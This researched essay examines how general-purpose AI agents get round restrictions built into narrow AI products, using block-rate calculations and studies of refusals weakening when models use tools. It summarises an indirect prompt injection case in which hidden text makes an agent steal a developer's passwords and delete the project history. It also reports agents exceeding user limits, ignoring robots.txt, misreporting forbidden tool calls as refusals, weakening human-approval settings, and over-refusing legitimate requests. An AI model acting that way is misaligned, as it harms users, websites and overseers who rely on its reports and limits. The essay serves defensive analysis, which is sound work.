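# How general-purpose AI agents get around restrictions built into narrow AI products

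## What narrow products, general-purpose agents and built-in restrictions are

A narrow AI product does one kind of task, such as recommending shoes or helping with homework. A general-purpose agent is an AI system that pursues a user's goal over many steps with broad tools, such as a browser, a phone screen and code. Companies often limit what a narrow product will do, to make it safer or to avoid conflict with other businesses. For example, a chatbot will not fetch an article that the publisher has blocked, and a shop allows only its own assistant. A built-in restriction is a limit like these on one feature or one way of using a service, and it applies only there. A user who also has a general-purpose agent may get the withheld result by a different route, which we call substitution.

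ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in chatbot that OpenAI released in October 2025, is a small example. *The ChatGPT Atlas browser still feels like Googling with extra steps* (Roth, 2025), a hands-on test for The Verge, found that ChatGPT would say it could not complete a task on a website unless the user had first turned on agent mode, which only paying customers had. With agent mode on, the same chatbot took ten minutes to add three items to an Amazon cart based on recent browsing history. Without agent mode, it had no means of clicking anything, though OpenAI had not forbidden it to shop. Its statement that it could not do the task was therefore accurate about the chat feature but a poor guide to what a customer could get from OpenAI.

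### How a browser agent works

Most of these agents work through a web browser. *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues, 2025) tests eight of them and defines a browser agent as a browser combined with a model, usually a large language model of the type behind ChatGPT. The companies add their own software to an existing browser, such as Chrome, Chromium or Firefox. This software describes the current page to the model, receives an instruction about what to do there, carries it out, and then either stops or repeats the process.

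OpenAI's guide for developers describes the exchange between the model and the developer's software. The developer sends a task in ordinary language, such as opening a panel of search filters, if it is not already open, and typing "penguin" into the search box. The model's first reply may be just a request for a screenshot. Once the software sends one, the model replies with actions, such as left-clicking at a point 405 pixels across and 157 down and then typing the word. The model acts on the browser only through ordinary software, which turns each action into mouse and keyboard input, captures the new screen and returns it. This repeats until the model sends no more actions. OpenAI advises developers to then check the outcome themselves rather than rely on the model's closing message.

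The agent can make only nine requests: click, double-click, drag, move, scroll, press a key, type, wait and take a screenshot. None of them is specific to shopping, coursework or news. A shopping assistant may have a checkout function that its maker can delete, but a browser agent has no separate function for buying, because it uses the same click to buy a kettle as to open a menu.

Some agents read the text of a page and a list of its controls instead of looking at a picture of it. OpenAI recommends that GPT-6 Astra, one of its recent models, write short programs to operate the page, so that a single reply can cover many clicks. Agents also differ in speed. When Consumer Reports had several AI browsers book a table at a Mexican restaurant in Tucson, Atlas moved the cursor through the booking site OpenTable and reached the final confirmation in about 90 seconds. Comet, a browser from the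 AI search company Perplexity, took nearly three minutes, after first searching the Caribbean.

A general-purpose agent can act on websites while logged in as the user, so a shop or school receives the agent's clicks from the user's account. Websites use small files called cookies to remember who has logged in until the session expires. Ukani and colleagues point out that some agents run in the user's main browser profile. According to OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*, ChatGPT can work in the user's regular Chrome, including on sites where the user has already signed in. OpenAI also runs a cloud browser on a separate computer, which starts with none of the user's cookies. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the user logs in there through a form that hides the password from the model, and later tasks reuse the session.

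An agent can also work without a browser. *China's Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026) describes the Doubao phone, which the Chinese companies ByteDance and ZTE released in December 2025. The phone's operating system includes an agent that sees the whole screen and taps as if it were the user.

### Agents, API clients and crawlers

Programs were using online services long before language models could, mostly in two ways that are easier for the service's owner to govern.

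One is the API, an interface through which programs request data or actions from a service. The owner decides what the interface offers, and a request for anything else fails. Sacks gives the example of Meituan, a Chinese booking platform that is not open to third-party apps. It also does not support the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI systems to other software that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. An assistant that relied on such connections could not book a table there. An agent that operates the screen can still use the buttons Meituan built for people, unless Meituan finds a way to block it.

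OpenAI has built this fallback into ChatGPT. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, from July 2026, described the browser as the tool for public websites where a connected app could not complete the task. In the current version, ChatGPT chooses between app, plugin and browser without the user having to select one. Substitution can therefore be the software's normal way of finishing a task, even when the user hasn't planned it.

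The other old way is the crawler, a program that fetches web pages automatically, often in bulk for a search index. A well-behaved crawler identifies itself in its user-agent string, a line of text that tells the website what software is visiting. The website's owner can use a file called robots.txt to ask particular automated visitors to stay away from particular pages. Amazon uses its file to ask this of two of OpenAI's visitors, ChatGPT-User for live browsing and OAI-SearchBot for search, according to Tom's Guide's *Amazon blocks ChatGPT's new research feature amid the festive season*. ChatGPT's Shopping Research, a narrow product from November 2025 that compiles buyer's guides, draws only on websites that permit OpenAI's browsing agents, as Digiday's *OpenAI's new ChatGPT shopping tool promises 'in-depth' research* reports, and so it leaves Amazon out. This exclusion depends on OpenAI's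 software identifying itself and on OpenAI complying with Amazon's request.

This arrangement works poorly for an agent in the user's own browser, because the program requesting the page is the one the user shops with every day. Websites have other ways to detect agents, which sometimes work. In TechRadar's *I tried to get ChatGPT Agent (and Gemini) to shop on Amazon*, a reporter asked ChatGPT Agent, an earlier OpenAI product, to buy dental chews, and every attempt ended at an error page. Yet Atlas had filled Roth's Amazon cart. ChatGPT Agent ran its browser in the cloud, whereas the Atlas agent worked in the user's current browsing session, according to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas*. This difference may explain why only Atlas could shop on Amazon, though neither reporter tried to isolate the cause.

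### One purchase in four terms

Arguments about where to place a restriction depend on the distinctions between a feature, a surface, a capability and an action, which a single grocery order can illustrate. Android Authority's *Welcome to dystopia* (2025) describes how a reporter asked ChatGPT's agent mode to buy everything for a homemade pizza from Walmart. The agent searched for dough, sauce, mozzarella and pepperoni, skipped a frozen pizza that appeared in the pepperoni results, and filled the cart within four minutes. It then went to the checkout page and handed control to the reporter to log in and enter payment details. The reporter chose not to log in, so the order did not go through.

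The feature was agent mode, a named function of ChatGPT that OpenAI offered to subscribers and could withdraw. The surface, meaning the place where a user or program interacts with a service, was Walmart's website; a phone app or an API for the same shop would be a different surface. The capability, meaning what the system could do regardless of where it did it, was finding suitable goods on a website and putting them in a cart. The action, meaning the particular act with an effect in the world, would have been placing the order, but no order was placed.

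To prevent that order, OpenAI could have removed the feature, but the reporter could then have used another company's agent. Walmart did guard its surface with a screen that required a human to press and hold a button, but the agent handed that step to the reporter, who got through in about ten seconds. Restricting the capability would have meant stopping the model from reading pages and clicking on them, which would also have blocked the same reporter's search for used cars on Facebook Marketplace. The order was easiest to stop at the action itself, because it required an account and a means of payment, which the reporter could provide or withhold. If a customer had already been signed in with a card on file, the agent would not have had to stop there unless its maker or the shop required it.

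### Who imposes the restriction

Some restrictions come from the maker of the AI product. In *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*, OpenAI said it had barred the Atlas agent from running code in the browser, downloading files and installing extensions. On its Plus and Pro plans, OpenAI limits its newest agents, called Dots, to users aged 18 and over, according to *Getting started with your dot*. OpenAI also designs the cloud browser to request confirmation before a payment or booking.

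Other restrictions come from the platform, meaning the website, shop or app on which the agent acts. Walmart's press-and-hold screen is an example. OpenAI's help page for the cloud browser distinguishes actions that ChatGPT may restrict from blocks on automated visitors, which are the website's decision. OpenAI invites website operators to add the cloud browser to their list of admitted visitors. It advises users who meet a block to try another website or open the page in their own browser.

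The maker of an AI product knows exactly which software it is restricting because it built that software. But it can't restrict a rival's agent, and its own next product may undo the restriction. A platform can set terms for every company's agent, but only on its own site. To enforce those terms, it must first distinguish the agent from the customer, and in a signed-in session the agent appears to be the customer.

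Amazon's absence from Shopping Research is a mixed case, because Amazon stated the restriction and OpenAI carried it out. Much of the absence comes from OpenAI's decision to stay off Amazon's site, though to users it looks as if Amazon is blocking access.

### What the public can use in late 2026

By December 2026, general-purpose agents are ordinary consumer products. OpenAI's Dots live inside ChatGPT and can browse the web, send emails and make purchases through accounts the user connects. They launched in September on the $100-a-month plan and opened to the $20 plan on 2 December (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). They can sign in to websites through a password manager. Subscribers in the United States can also approve purchases and complete them inside ChatGPT through a feature called Wallet (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots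 to more people in ChatGPT*, Dots notice that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, check the shop's price-match policy and start a refund request once the user agrees. Meta's rival, Muse, is free. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said the company plans to fund it with a cut of transactions (*OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day*, 2026), which gives Meta a direct interest in purchases going through. A startup called Instinct has a similar assistant. xAI's Grok Bot has a lasting cloud computer with a browser, a command line and files, and it stays signed in between tasks (xAI, *Use the computer and apps*). Anthropic's model Claude can work inside Chrome through an extension (Anthropic, *Claude in Chrome*).

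The AI browsers that drew attention in 2025 have done less well. OpenAI's Atlas stopped working on 9 August 2026 after 292 days, without ever reaching Windows or phones, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI用1年时间证明，你并不用为AI换浏览器* (2026), a Chinese retrospective on AI browsers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* confirms the closure. The Browser Company stopped developing its Arc browser in May 2025 to work on an AI browser, Dia, and the business-software firm Atlassian bought the company for $610 million that September. Perplexity took over the team behind another browser, Sidekick, which closed in August 2025. Sidekick's old address now leads to Perplexity's Comet, which was still running when the retrospective appeared. AI browsers together hold less than one per cent of the market, and Chrome has kept about two-thirds.

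The agents remained available after the browsers closed. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*, calls the closure a reshuffle in which the ChatGPT desktop app took over the agent's work, with a built-in browser alongside the one in the cloud. In August 2026, 9to5Mac reported that OpenAI recommends its Chrome extension for tasks that need the user's existing signed-in session. OpenAI had barred the Atlas agent from downloading files, but the built-in browser that replaced it can download them.

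## When an agent makes a restriction ineffective

Substitution means getting a withheld result by another route while the restriction itself keeps working. For example, if a chatbot will not fetch a publisher's article, the user can have a browser agent open the page and summarise it. The result does not have to be identical, as long as it serves the user's purpose. If a buyer's guide leaves Amazon out, an agent can do roughly the same job by clicking through Amazon's pages and listing five good kettles.

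An agent makes a restriction ineffective in this way when four conditions hold:

1. The user can reach the result by a route that does not use the restricted feature.
2. The agent is able to take that route.
3. No check on that route stops the agent.
4. The route costs the user little money, time and effort.

An agent can usually get around a restriction in a company's AI product by using the company's website, because companies built their websites for people and mostly keep them open to the public. An exception would be a discount that a shop offers only through its own assistant, since an agent couldn't find it elsewhere if the shop withdrew it there. A company can also keep a restriction effective by blocking agents from its website, as Amazon did when its site returned an error page to every attempt by ChatGPT Agent.

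Many restrictions on convenience features worked because most people would not bother to open the article or fill the cart by hand, although a determined user always could. An agent does that tedious work for them. But *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), a study of people who use AI to answer paid online surveys, found no sign that its participants were using browser agents in July and August 2025. Few people had access to such agents then, and the study adds that quotas and subscription fees make them less profitable for this purpose than asking a chatbot directly.

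### Complete mediation

The security principle of complete mediation explains why a restriction on one feature can be bypassed. It requires the system to check every attempt to reach every protected object. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) includes it among eight design principles for shared computers. Saltzer and Schroeder picture a wall around the object, with a door and a guard who knows which visitors to admit.

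Leaving the checkout function out of a shopping assistant does not meet this standard if the company wants to control ordering, because the shop's checkout page still accepts orders from anyone who reaches it. To meet the standard, the shop would have to check every order, whether it came from a person, the shop's own assistant or an outside agent.

The principle also requires a foolproof way to identify where each request comes from, which a shop often lacks when an agent works in the customer's signed-in session. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary, too, of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, as a login cookie does. A shop that checked the customer's password on Monday accepts an agent's click on Thursday because of Monday's check.

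Saltzer and Schroeder thought the biggest complication of shared computers was that an intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user. This is the normal case in substitution. The customer is allowed to buy the kettle and the student is allowed to submit the quiz, and the shop or school objects only to software doing it for them. If the shop or school checks only whether the account has permission, the agent will pass.

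Some companies never tried to block every route. OpenAI kept Shopping Research off Amazon's pages but did not promise to keep all its other products off them. Such a restriction may do everything its maker promised and still not achieve what the other business hoped for.

### Jailbreaks, planted instructions and agents that overstep

In a jailbreak, the user tricks the restricted product's own model into dropping a refusal, for example by using an invented story to get the chatbot to fetch the blocked article. People sometimes use the word more loosely for any way around an AI restriction. The model's maker can respond to a jailbreak by training the model to refuse more firmly, but this doesn't prevent substitution unless the model behind the agent refuses the same request.

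An outsider can also plant instructions in material that an agent will read, which is called indirect prompt injection. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) describes a developer who asks OpenClaw, an agent with access to the developer's own files, to summarise recent problem reports about a software project. One report contains hidden text telling the agent to read the developer's passwords for a cloud service, send them to an outside address and delete the project's history. The agent complies, and the logs show only ordinary-looking steps. Unlike substitution, which gives the user what they asked for, this attack harms the user.

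The two also call for different defences. Chen and colleagues argue that the software around the model provides the decisive protection, for example through a layer that checks each proposed action against the permissions the user has granted. Such a layer protects a developer from a thief, but it doesn't protect a shop from a customer who wants the agent to buy something, unless the agent's provider is willing to enforce the shop's rules against its own customer.

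An agent can also go past a limit without its user asking it to, and OpenAI published a series of such cases involving its own agents during 2026. These cases are harder to distinguish from substitution because users seldom dictate each step. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of the technical and safety features of agents on the market, reports that Perplexity has defended agents that ignore robots.txt at a user's request by saying that AI assistants work "just like a human assistant". The argument has some force, since nobody expects a secretary to check robots.txt before opening a web page. But it shows only that the user wanted the page, and the user may not have chosen how the agent got it. For example, a user who tells an agent to order dental chews may not know that the shop excludes agents. According to the index, Comet carries on by itself once started, whereas ChatGPT Agent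 stops for approval before sensitive operations.

A workable definition is that a bypass is user-directed if the agent stays within the task and access the user gave it, and agent-initiated if it exceeds either. Ordering the chews from a shop that excludes agents is user-directed, even if the software picked the shop, but spending $80 against the user's $50 limit is agent-initiated. In user-directed bypasses, some users knowingly send an agent past a block, while others never learn that there was one. A rule addressed to users can influence only those who know about the block. For the rest, the agent's provider has to act, because its software chose the route.

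### How much blocking is left

A small calculation shows how far substitution can weaken a restriction. The numbers in it are illustrative. Suppose that a feature blocks a share b of all attempts to get some result. A share s of the blocked attempts then move to an agent, which succeeds with probability p. The effective block rate, meaning the share of all attempts that end in failure, is

b(1 − sp).

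If a feature blocks 950 of 1,000 attempts, then b = 0.95. If s = 0.1 and p = 0.6, then 95 of the blocked attempts go to an agent and 57 of those succeed. The other 893 still fail, so the effective block rate is 0.893. If s = 0.8 and p = 0.9, then 760 go to an agent, 684 succeed and 266 still fail. The effective block rate is then 0.266, although the feature itself blocks 95 per cent of attempts in both cases.

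| Share of blocked attempts that move to an agent (s) | Effective block rate if p = 0.6 | Effective block rate if p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.893 | 0.865 |
| 0.4 | 0.722 | 0.608 |
| 0.8 | 0.494 | 0.266 |

The agent undoes a fraction sp of the blocking, however good the feature is. With s = 0.8 and p = 0.9, improving the feature until it blocked every attempt would raise the effective blocking rate only from 0.266 to 0.28. Adding a check on the agent's route would do more by lowering p, as would making the agent slower or more expensive to use, which lowers s.

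The two values of p are close to 2024 results on WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on real websites. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) gives success rates of about 59 per cent for the agent introduced with the benchmark and 89.1 per cent for a later system, Browser Use. Agents have improved since then. Perplexity rated the assistant it launched in Comet in November 2025 as 23 per cent better than its predecessor. But p can be far lower than either figure on a site that detects the agent, or if the agent declines the task, as some agents did when *A Penny for Your Prompts* tested them on surveys in February 2026.

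### How many people turn to an agent

Surveys and usage counts suggest a range for s but do not measure it directly, because they do not observe people at the moment a feature refuses their request. *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them* (Rijo, 2026) describes a survey of 7,675 people, which found that 8 per cent of American adults used agentic AI in June 2026. The 40 per cent are those who would hand over at least one everyday task. No more than about one person in eight would hand over any single task, with 12 per cent willing to let an agent book a restaurant, 11 per cent buy groceries and 5 per cent buy a car. Channel V Media, the public relations firm behind the survey, sells help with getting brands into AI answers, so it has no obvious reason to understate the numbers. Chatbot use is far more common, at 49 per cent of American adults in a February survey by the Pew Research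 Center, reported by The Next Web (2026).

People who have access to an agent may not keep using it. According to The Information's *What Went Wrong With OpenAI's Year of Agents?*, ChatGPT Agent reached four million weekly users around its launch in July 2025, about 11 per cent of ChatGPT's paying users at the time, but fell below one million within months. A person with knowledge of the project said that people did not quite know what to do with the agent.

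The agents of 2026 have more users than earlier ones. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts for Meta's Muse in a month and a half. Fewer use it regularly. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cites internal figures from a few weeks after the launch, when just over three million people gave it at least one prompt a week. OpenAI's work agents passed 10 million weekly users in July, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026), but about 8 million of those used Codex, which began as a coding tool. For a restriction that affects the general public, an s of about 0.1 therefore looks reasonable for 2026, though it may be too high for many tasks.

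Some groups use agents much more than the general public does. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) screened 64 students, most of them in computer science, for a study of OpenClaw, and 64 per cent said they had already used an agentic tool. Having tried an agent doesn't mean that a student turns to one whenever a feature blocks a request, but among such students s could plausibly be several times 0.1.

The best evidence on what people do with a browser agent comes from *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Harvard and at Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser. They analysed hundreds of millions of queries to Comet from July to October 2025. Coursework was the largest detailed category, at 13 per cent of the requests that had the agent act, followed by shopping for goods at 9 per cent. Help with exercises was the most common single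 task. The two largest categories are thus among the areas where schools and companies most want restrictions to hold. However, the study covers only people who had chosen an AI browser, and it compares groups of these users without reporting what share of them used the agent at all.

Yang and colleagues also found that the average user from the first group to get Comet made nine times as many agent requests as the average user who joined once it was open to everyone. This matters because s is a share of attempts, and a few people may make most of the attempts. Suppose that one blocked user in ten turns to an agent and makes nine times as many attempts as each of the others. These users then account for half of all blocked attempts, so s is 0.5 even though 90 per cent of blocked users never use an agent. With b = 0.95 and p = 0.9, the effective block rate falls to 0.52.

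People's willingness to use an agent also depends on the task. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 American adults about 45 possible uses of an agent. People were keener to automate a task when they trusted the agent, had already used AI for it or expected to save money, and less keen when they thought automation would take away some personal fulfilment. Many wanted the agent to do most of the work while they kept the final say. These findings suggest that a shop trying to keep agents away from its bargains should expect a larger share of its visitors to use agents than a crossword website should.

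The nearest evidence for an s of about 0.8 comes from OpenAI's own staff. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) presents them as a preview of agent use once the obstacles to adoption are small, since they have no usage limits and share a lot of know-how. The average lawyer or recruiter there now produces more than 85 per cent of their AI output with Codex, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026). That figure counts tokens, the small pieces of text that a model generates, and an agent generates many of them for each task, so the share of tasks is probably lower. These employees also work for the company that sells the agent. An s of 0.8 is plausible for such a group, or for a future in which agents are as common as search engines, but it does not describe the public in 2026.

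### Whether a leaky restriction is worth having

Google's decision to pause a homework button in Chrome may seem pointless if an agent can do the homework anyway. Saltzer and Schroeder's view lends this objection some support. They held that a mechanism for preventing mistakes has little value as protection if people can deliberately bypass it. Some harms also require only one successful attempt. Once one agent has copied a confidential document, its user can send it to everyone. At an effective block rate of 0.893, ten independent attempts have a 68 per cent chance of at least one success.

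But most of the harms that concern schools, shops and publishers add up gradually. Each quiz that a student completes unaided is worth something, whatever the other students do. Stopping 893 attempts in 1,000 therefore gives most of the benefit of a perfect block, and stopping 266 still gives some. Many people also use a tempting button without planning to cheat. Saltzer and Schroeder considered mechanisms against accidents often essential, though they did not count them as protection.

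How long this friction lasts depends on what it consists of. Saltzer and Schroeder suggest comparing the work needed to get around a mechanism with the resources of the person trying to do so. A four-letter password has 456,976 possibilities, enough to deter someone who has to type each guess but not to stop a computer that tries a million a second. Agents similarly weaken restrictions that rely on tedium, such as a form with forty fields, because the user no longer has to fill it in. Friction lasts longer when it requires something only the user can supply, such as a payment or a fresh login.

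A restriction can also support a norm. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines a "prescript" as a rule that people must follow before they get access, which gives them a chance to consider whether they need it. The rule discourages abuse without making it impossible. A notice that a quiz is for unaided work can discourage an undecided student from getting help, and the student also learns from it what the others are supposed to be doing. Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon (2026), in *Impacts of AI in Higher Education*, surveyed 1,201 undergraduates at Dartmouth College along with a national sample. Many of the students felt pressure to use AI on graded take-home work to keep up, and they reported much more misuse by their peers than by themselves. They may be underreporting their own misuse or overestimating everyone else's. Either way, s depends partly on what people believe others are doing. A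 public rule can slow its rise, but a rule that everyone sees others breaking may speed it up.

Third, a leaky restriction can provide a record of violations. Saltzer and Schroeder accept that contracts can partly replace technical protection, and they describe mechanisms that reliably reveal a breach without preventing it. With an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet, for example, a thief can get in, but the owner will see the damage. Similarly, a website owner who states a rule and logs visitors can later show that a company knew about the rule and ignored it. This works only if the agent leaves a recognisable trace, which an agent using the customer's own browser may not do. The record's value as evidence then depends on the courts.

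Despite these benefits, a restriction may push people towards something worse. The maker of a homework helper can design it to give hints, while a general-purpose agent may simply finish the assignment. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found no safety evaluations specific to Comet's agent and no documented testing by outsiders, so a user who leaves a carefully tested narrow product for such an agent may be taking on more risk. Suppose that a successful attempt through the agent does k times as much harm as one through the original feature. If each attempt does one unit of harm without the restriction, the average with it is (1 − b) + bspk, which is smaller only if spk is less than 1. When s = 0.1 and p = 0.6, the restriction increases average harm only if k is more than about 17, but when s = 0.8 and p = 0.9, it does so if k is more than about 1.4.

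## Whether a model's refusals carry over from chat to tools

A restriction would be harder to get around if it were built into the model, because a user who switched from a chatbot to an agent running the same model would meet it again. Companies already train models to refuse some requests by rewarding them for declining harmful ones, which adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Such a model-level safeguard should in principle work wherever the model runs, whereas a feature-level safeguard, such as leaving out a checkout function, works in only one product. In the calculation of the effective block rate, a refusal that carried over would lower p, the agent's chance of success, on every route.

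A model trained to refuse a task still has the ability to do it. It has to recognise and decline each harmful request, and several research groups have found that models do this less reliably when they can use tools than when they can only chat.

### Safeguards in the model and around it

Some of the caution that users see comes from software around the model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that block some tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of these limits for vetted people and organisations. The extra safeguards are therefore part of the product and would not carry over if the model were used elsewhere.

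The same is true of a system prompt, the text that a product's maker places before the user's request. The system prompt on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website, includes safety instructions that improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests. In July 2026, Anthropic reported a similar improvement for Claude Opus 5 when it compared claude.ai with the API without a system prompt. A developer who builds an agent on the API gets the trained refusals but has to supply any further instructions.

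### BrowserART

*Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2024) compared eight models as chatbots and as browser agents. Its test set, BrowserART, contains 100 harmful tasks for a browser agent, each with a matching chat request. In one pair, the chatbot had to write an email persuading someone to reveal their social security number, and the agent had to write such an email to a particular person. Just over half the tasks involved harmful interactions with a website, such as repeated attempts to log in to a stranger's account. The researchers ran 77 of the tasks on imitation websites to avoid harming anyone.

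Without a jailbreak, GPT-4o attempted 12 per cent of the tasks as a chatbot and 74 per cent as a browser agent. The GPT-4 Turbo agent attempted 67 per cent. The agents running the other six models attempted between 10 per cent (Llama 3.1) and 25 per cent (Gemini 1.5), so rates varied widely between models even in 2024. These rates include attempts that the agent did not finish. GPT-4o judged the responses and made some errors in both directions, but Kumar and colleagues did not think the errors changed the overall result.

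An agent reads far more text than a chatbot, including a description of the web page and a record of its earlier actions. To test whether length alone weakened refusals, Kumar and colleagues added a Wikipedia page of about 25,000 tokens before each chat request. Only Gemini attempted more of the tasks as a result. They suspected that the complexity of an agent's input still played a part, and that refusal training had included too few browser tasks. They also found that some agents wrote an apology and then continued to click on the page.

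### Tests of newer models

The 2026 tests cover newer models but use different tasks, so comparing their rates with BrowserART's does not give a trend. They do show more precisely which changes make models refuse less. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, harmful requests from AgentHarm, an existing set of tasks for agents, and changed one thing at a time. Telling the models that they were agents made little difference. Showing them the relevant tools lowered refusals in all eight, even with an instruction to reply in words, and telling them to use a tool lowered refusals further.

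| Model | Refusals in chat | Tools visible, told to reply in words | Told to use a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 39.5% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 96.8% | 73.0% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 97.1% | 74.4% | 53.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.2% | 64.2% | 60.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5% | 79.1% | 67.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 72.5% | 53.5% | 45.4% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 99.8% | 82.6% | 79.4% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5% | 85.0% | 78.0% |

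In seven of the eight models, more than half of the total drop came as soon as the tools were visible. The rates at the two ends of the table were measured differently, since another model judged the chat answers, while a call to the relevant tool counted as compliance. That could distort a small difference, but it can hardly explain a fall from 94 to 10 per cent. Rodríguez and colleagues turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could, so the rates may differ for agents that reason before acting.

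Rodríguez and colleagues examined models' internal activity to test whether models refuse less with tools because they fail to notice the harm. From this activity, the researchers could tell harmful requests from harmless ones about as well with tools as without. With tools, however, the models needed a much stronger signal of harm before they refused.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on 384 harmful requests each, in matched chat and tool versions. Of the requests a model refused in chat, between 10 per cent (Command R 7B) and 52 per cent (Qwen3 14B) led to an unsafe tool call in the tool version. The tool versions named the tools to use, so the wording differed as well as the setting. To try to prevent the unsafe calls, Gupta and colleagues restored the internal signal associated with refusal to its level in chat. In most models this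 prevented only a minority of them, mainly by stopping the model from using any tool. Pushing the signal high enough to prevent nearly all of them also blocked harmless tool use or spoiled the output.

Commercial models have the same difficulty to varying degrees. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, ran agents on a physical phone with real apps and gave them 50 tasks that would break Chinese regulations, such as posting a scam message. A human reviewer approved each step and held back the final harmful one. With plain requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 43 of the 50 tasks, while GPT-5.4 completed 3 and refused 38. Two open-weight agents, AutoGLM-Phone and GUI-Owl, completed 48 and 39 and refused none. Yet GUI-Owl classified 68.8 per cent of such instructions as harmful when it was simply asked whether they were. A model's trained refusals also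 have no effect when an agent runs on a different model.

An agent's brand can mislead users about what it will refuse. In *AgentHazard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder in place of Claude, so any refusals Anthropic had trained into Claude were absent. The agent carried out the harmful objective in 73.63 per cent of cases.

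Anthropic has found the problem in its own models too. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet*, Anthropic found kinds of misuse in pilot tests that were absent or much rarer in text-only use. It concluded that its standard alignment training was "likely less effective in GUI settings", where the model operates a graphical interface. Claude Opus 4.5 had given similar results. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests at rates comparable to other recent Claude models.

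More training can help, but it can also make a model less useful to ordinary users. Claude Sonnet 5, from June 2026, refuses malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic found that it also refuses more legitimate ones.

### What instructions and outside checks add

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) measured how much the system prompt affects whether models make forbidden tool calls. It gave six commercial and open-weight models simulated tools in settings such as finance, education and law, and analysed 17,420 runs. Most of the harmful scenarios used jailbreaks, so the results are weaker evidence about plain requests than BrowserART's. With an ordinary system prompt, GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden tool calls in 31 per cent of the harmful runs. Adding instructions to check for authorisation and protect personal data raised this to 73 per cent, and raised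 Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate from 80 to 95 per cent.

Claude led mostly because it used no tools in 74 per cent of runs with the ordinary prompt. In runs where they used at least one tool, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11 to 24 per cent of the time. A low rate of harmful actions can therefore mean that an agent does little of anything.

The models' written answers did not reliably show what they did. Cartagena and Teixeira counted 219 runs in which a model tried a forbidden tool call despite the safety instructions, then refused in its final answer. When the system prompt encouraged GPT-5.2 to use tools, 211 of its 266 written refusals came with such a call. A provider that checks only the written answers would record all of these runs as successes.

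Cartagena and Teixeira also tried software that checked each tool call and blocked forbidden ones. As one would expect from complete mediation, far less private information reached the user, even though the models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before. For GLM-4.7, the share of runs that leaked private information fell by 31 percentage points.

### Boiling the Frog

In a long task, the harmful request may arrive after many harmless ones. *Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 157 simulated office conversations of up to 20 turns. The agent can list, read and write files such as access lists, training records and approval rules. In most of the conversations, the user begins with ordinary edits and at some point asks for a change that would make a file unsafe. The user may also mention a deadline or a manager's wishes before asking. The agent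 fails only if the file ends up unsafe, whatever the agent says about the request. The other 22 conversations contain only harmless requests.

Across nine models, agents made the unsafe change in 44.4 per cent of 1,403 cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 20.5 per cent, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite the highest, at 92.9 per cent. The judge could not decide in about a fifth of the cases, and Bisconti and colleagues counted these as safe, so the true rate may be higher. They also ran each conversation only once per model, so the result for any single conversation is unreliable. Unsafe requests succeeded less often on the first turn than after a few turns of ordinary work.

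Models failed most often on requests to weaken human control over AI systems. The average failure rate was 93.3 per cent, and even the best model failed 70 per cent of the time. In one example, a settings file requires a person to approve each new release of an AI model, and the user eventually asks the agent to change that requirement. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that models may fail to refuse such edits because they look like routine office work. A restriction written in a file offers little protection if the agent has permission to edit the file, and they point out that approval steps outside the agent's reach should prevent many of these failures.

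The software around the model changed the results, sometimes misleadingly. Inside OpenAI's Codex, the failure rate of GPT-5.3 Codex fell from 23.1 to 3.8 per cent, but the model also rarely made the harmless edits. Its score on Bisconti and colleagues' second measure, which rewards an agent for doing legitimate work while avoiding unsafe changes, fell from 68.5 to 0.6 per cent.

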